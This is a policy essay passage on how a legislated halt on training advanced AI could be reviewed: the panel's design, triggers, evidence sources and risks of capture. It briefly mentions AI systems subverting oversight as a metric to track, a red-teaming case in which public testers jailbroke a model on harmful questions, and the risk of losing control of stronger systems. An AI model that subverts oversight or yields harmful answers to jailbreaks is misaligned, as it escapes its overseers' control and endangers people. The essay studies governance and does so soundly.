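Finke models his proposed treaty on the ozone regime, in which governments first committed to research and agreed binding limits two years later. His treaty would impose the limits at once and defer only the conditions for relaxing them. Seeing how the restrictions work for a few years should help the organisation write better conditions.

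The deadline is the weak point because any government that wanted the treaty to end could reject both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members could be enough, which would remove this veto from everyone outside it. Five years is also a long time to wait for conditions if AI keeps improving under the cap, so yearly reviews would be useful during the term as well as after it.

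### Events that trigger an early review

The law could bring a review forward after a serious incident, a major result in safety research, or evidence that a country outside the halt was catching up. Early reviews should be able to loosen the halt as well as tighten it.

Changes inside AI companies could be another trigger. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, how much research spending goes on capital, and how often AI systems subvert oversight. A sudden change in these figures could mean that AI was speeding up research within the permitted limits. Most such data now comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET. Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, but the reports go to the state's emergency office and are exempt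 from public records requests. Reviewers of a halt would need access to them.

Incidents should start a review but not decide its outcome. Finke warns that someone who wants to keep a restriction could cause incidents deliberately. A period without incidents also proves little, because the systems that remain legal are weaker than the ones the halt forbids.

### Who the reviewers are and what they can see

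Many of the people who understand general AI best have worked for its developers or for groups that safety donors fund. A panel that excluded them all would depend on briefings from the enforcement agency. A better panel would include people with opposing views, appointed by several bodies. It would publish members' interests and give each member a single fixed term, so that nobody has to please an appointer to be reappointed. In the United States, congressional leaders could choose some members as long as the panel only investigated and advised, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress may not itself appoint officials who enforce the law.

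METR's work with Anthropic shows why reviewers of a legal halt should be able to demand records and run their own tests. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized a survey of how staff used the company's models for having too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and its case relied substantially on non-public evidence. Other experts therefore cannot fully check who is right, and Anthropic could refuse to cooperate next time.

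Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. They could notice things that a yearly visitor would miss, such as a training run disguised as maintenance, and could check compliance during a halt. But they would rely on the company's staff for much of their information and might come to share the company's outlook. The review body could reduce this risk by paying the evaluators itself and moving them between companies.

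The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research for governments, with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries. No single company or government controls it, so it would give reviewers a common starting point. However, it makes no policy recommendations and can include little about results that companies keep secret.

### The question and the answer

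The law should state the reasons for the halt and have reviewers assess how likely each reason is to still hold, whether a narrower rule would address it, and what losses the halt has caused in the past year. Reviewers could then find that one reason no longer holds while another does. Legislators would still have to decide how to weigh a possible catastrophe against lost benefits, which is a political judgement.

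Reviewers will often disagree. Suppose five of them put the chance that a danger remains at 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 70%. By the earlier rule, keeping the halt is better when this chance exceeds B / (B + H), where B is the benefit lost in another year of the halt and H is the loss from lifting it too soon. If H is 4 times B, the threshold is 20%, so lifting the halt is better if we use the median estimate of 10%, but keeping it is better if we use the average of 25%. If H is 99 times B, the threshold is 1%. All five estimates exceed it, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

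The law should specify in advance how to combine reviewers' estimates. Averaging them lets one reviewer change the result by giving an extreme figure. Using the median prevents that, but it can hide a minority's serious warning. Publishing every estimate with its reasons partly solves this problem.

The consequence of a late report should help neither side. If the halt lapsed whenever the report was late, developers would gain by withholding data. If the decision were postponed until the report was finished, as happened in New York's review of face recognition in schools, supporters of the halt would gain from delay. One solution is to publish the draft and the evidence on the due date, whatever state they are in, and hold the vote anyway.

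Any change after the review would also have to be quick. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that normal administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Congress could write the next, looser version of the restriction into the original law, so that a vote to adopt it would take effect without new rule-making.

### Judging systems that nobody may build

Reviewers of a halt on general AI have to judge systems that the halt prevents anyone from building. They have several sources of evidence, each with a drawback.

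| Source | What reviewers could learn | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI that remains legal | Whether safeguards work on weaker systems | The safeguards may fail on stronger ones |
| General models stored since before the halt | Whether new safety methods work on real general models | Thieves may target them, and they fall behind what developers could build |
| Licensed training in sealed laboratories | How stronger systems behave | Theft or loss of control, and an advantage for the chosen laboratories |
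| Countries outside the halt | What general AI does in everyday use | Little access, and other people bear the risk |
| Mathematical proofs of safety | Whether a safeguard should hold for a whole class of systems | Proofs may take decades, and many researchers doubt that they are feasible |

Tests can mislead even when the system already exists. In one test that Finke describes, testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful answers to ten questions. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Reviewers should therefore report how hard the testers tried as well as whether the system passed.

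Reviewers should probably start with stored models, because testing them does not require anyone to build something more dangerous. Sealed training would provide more relevant evidence, but it carries a risk that legislators should approve in a separate vote. Reviewers should also list the tests that the halt prevented, so that nobody mistakes a missing test for a failed one. That mistake helped keep cannabis in Schedule I.

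### A specification

This design is for a congressional halt on training models more capable than today's best. It does not specify the conditions for lifting the halt.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Nine people, each serving one six-year term. Party leaders in Congress choose four, the National Academies choose three, and the president chooses two. Members may not own shares in AI companies. |
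| Staff and money | The panel hires its own engineers. Congress sets its budget three years ahead. |
| Question | For each reason written into the law: how likely is it to still hold, what did the halt cost last year, and would a narrower rule work? |
| Interval | One report a year, using evidence no more than four months old. |
| Early review | Three members can start one after a serious incident, a major safety result or a foreign advance. The panel reports within 90 days. |
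| Access | The panel can test any stored model and read unredacted records. Companies and agencies that withhold them pay fines. |
| Missing evidence | The report lists every test that the halt prevented. |
| Disagreement | The panel uses the middle estimate and publishes all nine, with reasons. |
| Lateness | The panel publishes its draft and evidence on the due date. |
| Result | Both chambers vote within 60 days on the panel's proposal or, if it has none, on whether to keep the halt. The halt continues unless Congress changes it. |

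The required vote gives the review more force than Australia's Lockhart Review had, though Congress could still set aside its own timetable. A legislature that worries more about a halt lasting too long than ending too soon could add an expiry date.

### How interested parties could bend it

An enforcement agency would probably influence the review by controlling the panel's access to evidence. It could store the models on computers that cannot run the panel's tests, classify its own results as secret, or take months to approve each visit. The panel would then publish a thin draft on time, and legislators might treat the lack of evidence as a reason for caution. Keeping copies of the models at a second site under the panel's control would make this harder but would give thieves another target. The agency could also offer to lend the panel its own experts, which would save money but would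 again leave the panel getting its evidence from the agency it was reviewing.

A toolmaker that profited from the halt would focus on the question about the halt's drawbacks. It could commission studies showing that its products already did most of what general AI would do, so that the halt seemed to have few drawbacks. The studies might be accurate for the tasks the firm chose. The panel could demand the underlying data and ask customers which tasks the tools could not do. The firm might also support a "narrower rule" that let it use general models but kept them from its rivals, or hint at a well-paid job for a reviewer whose term was ending. Banning such jobs for several years would reduce that temptation but also put off some good candidates.

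An advocacy group that supported the halt could have the most influence before the review began, by persuading Congress to give a vague reason for the halt, such as "risks to society". Some risk to society would always remain, so the panel could never find that the reason had gone. A group that opposed the halt could press for a reason so narrow that a single successful test would remove it. After the law passed, either kind of group could press for early reviews whenever the news suited it. A limit of one early review a year would prevent repeated reviews, but a group could use up that review on a trivial incident and leave none for a serious one. The specification therefore lets three panel members decide whether an event deserves a review, although a determined group would then try to get three sympathetic people appointed.
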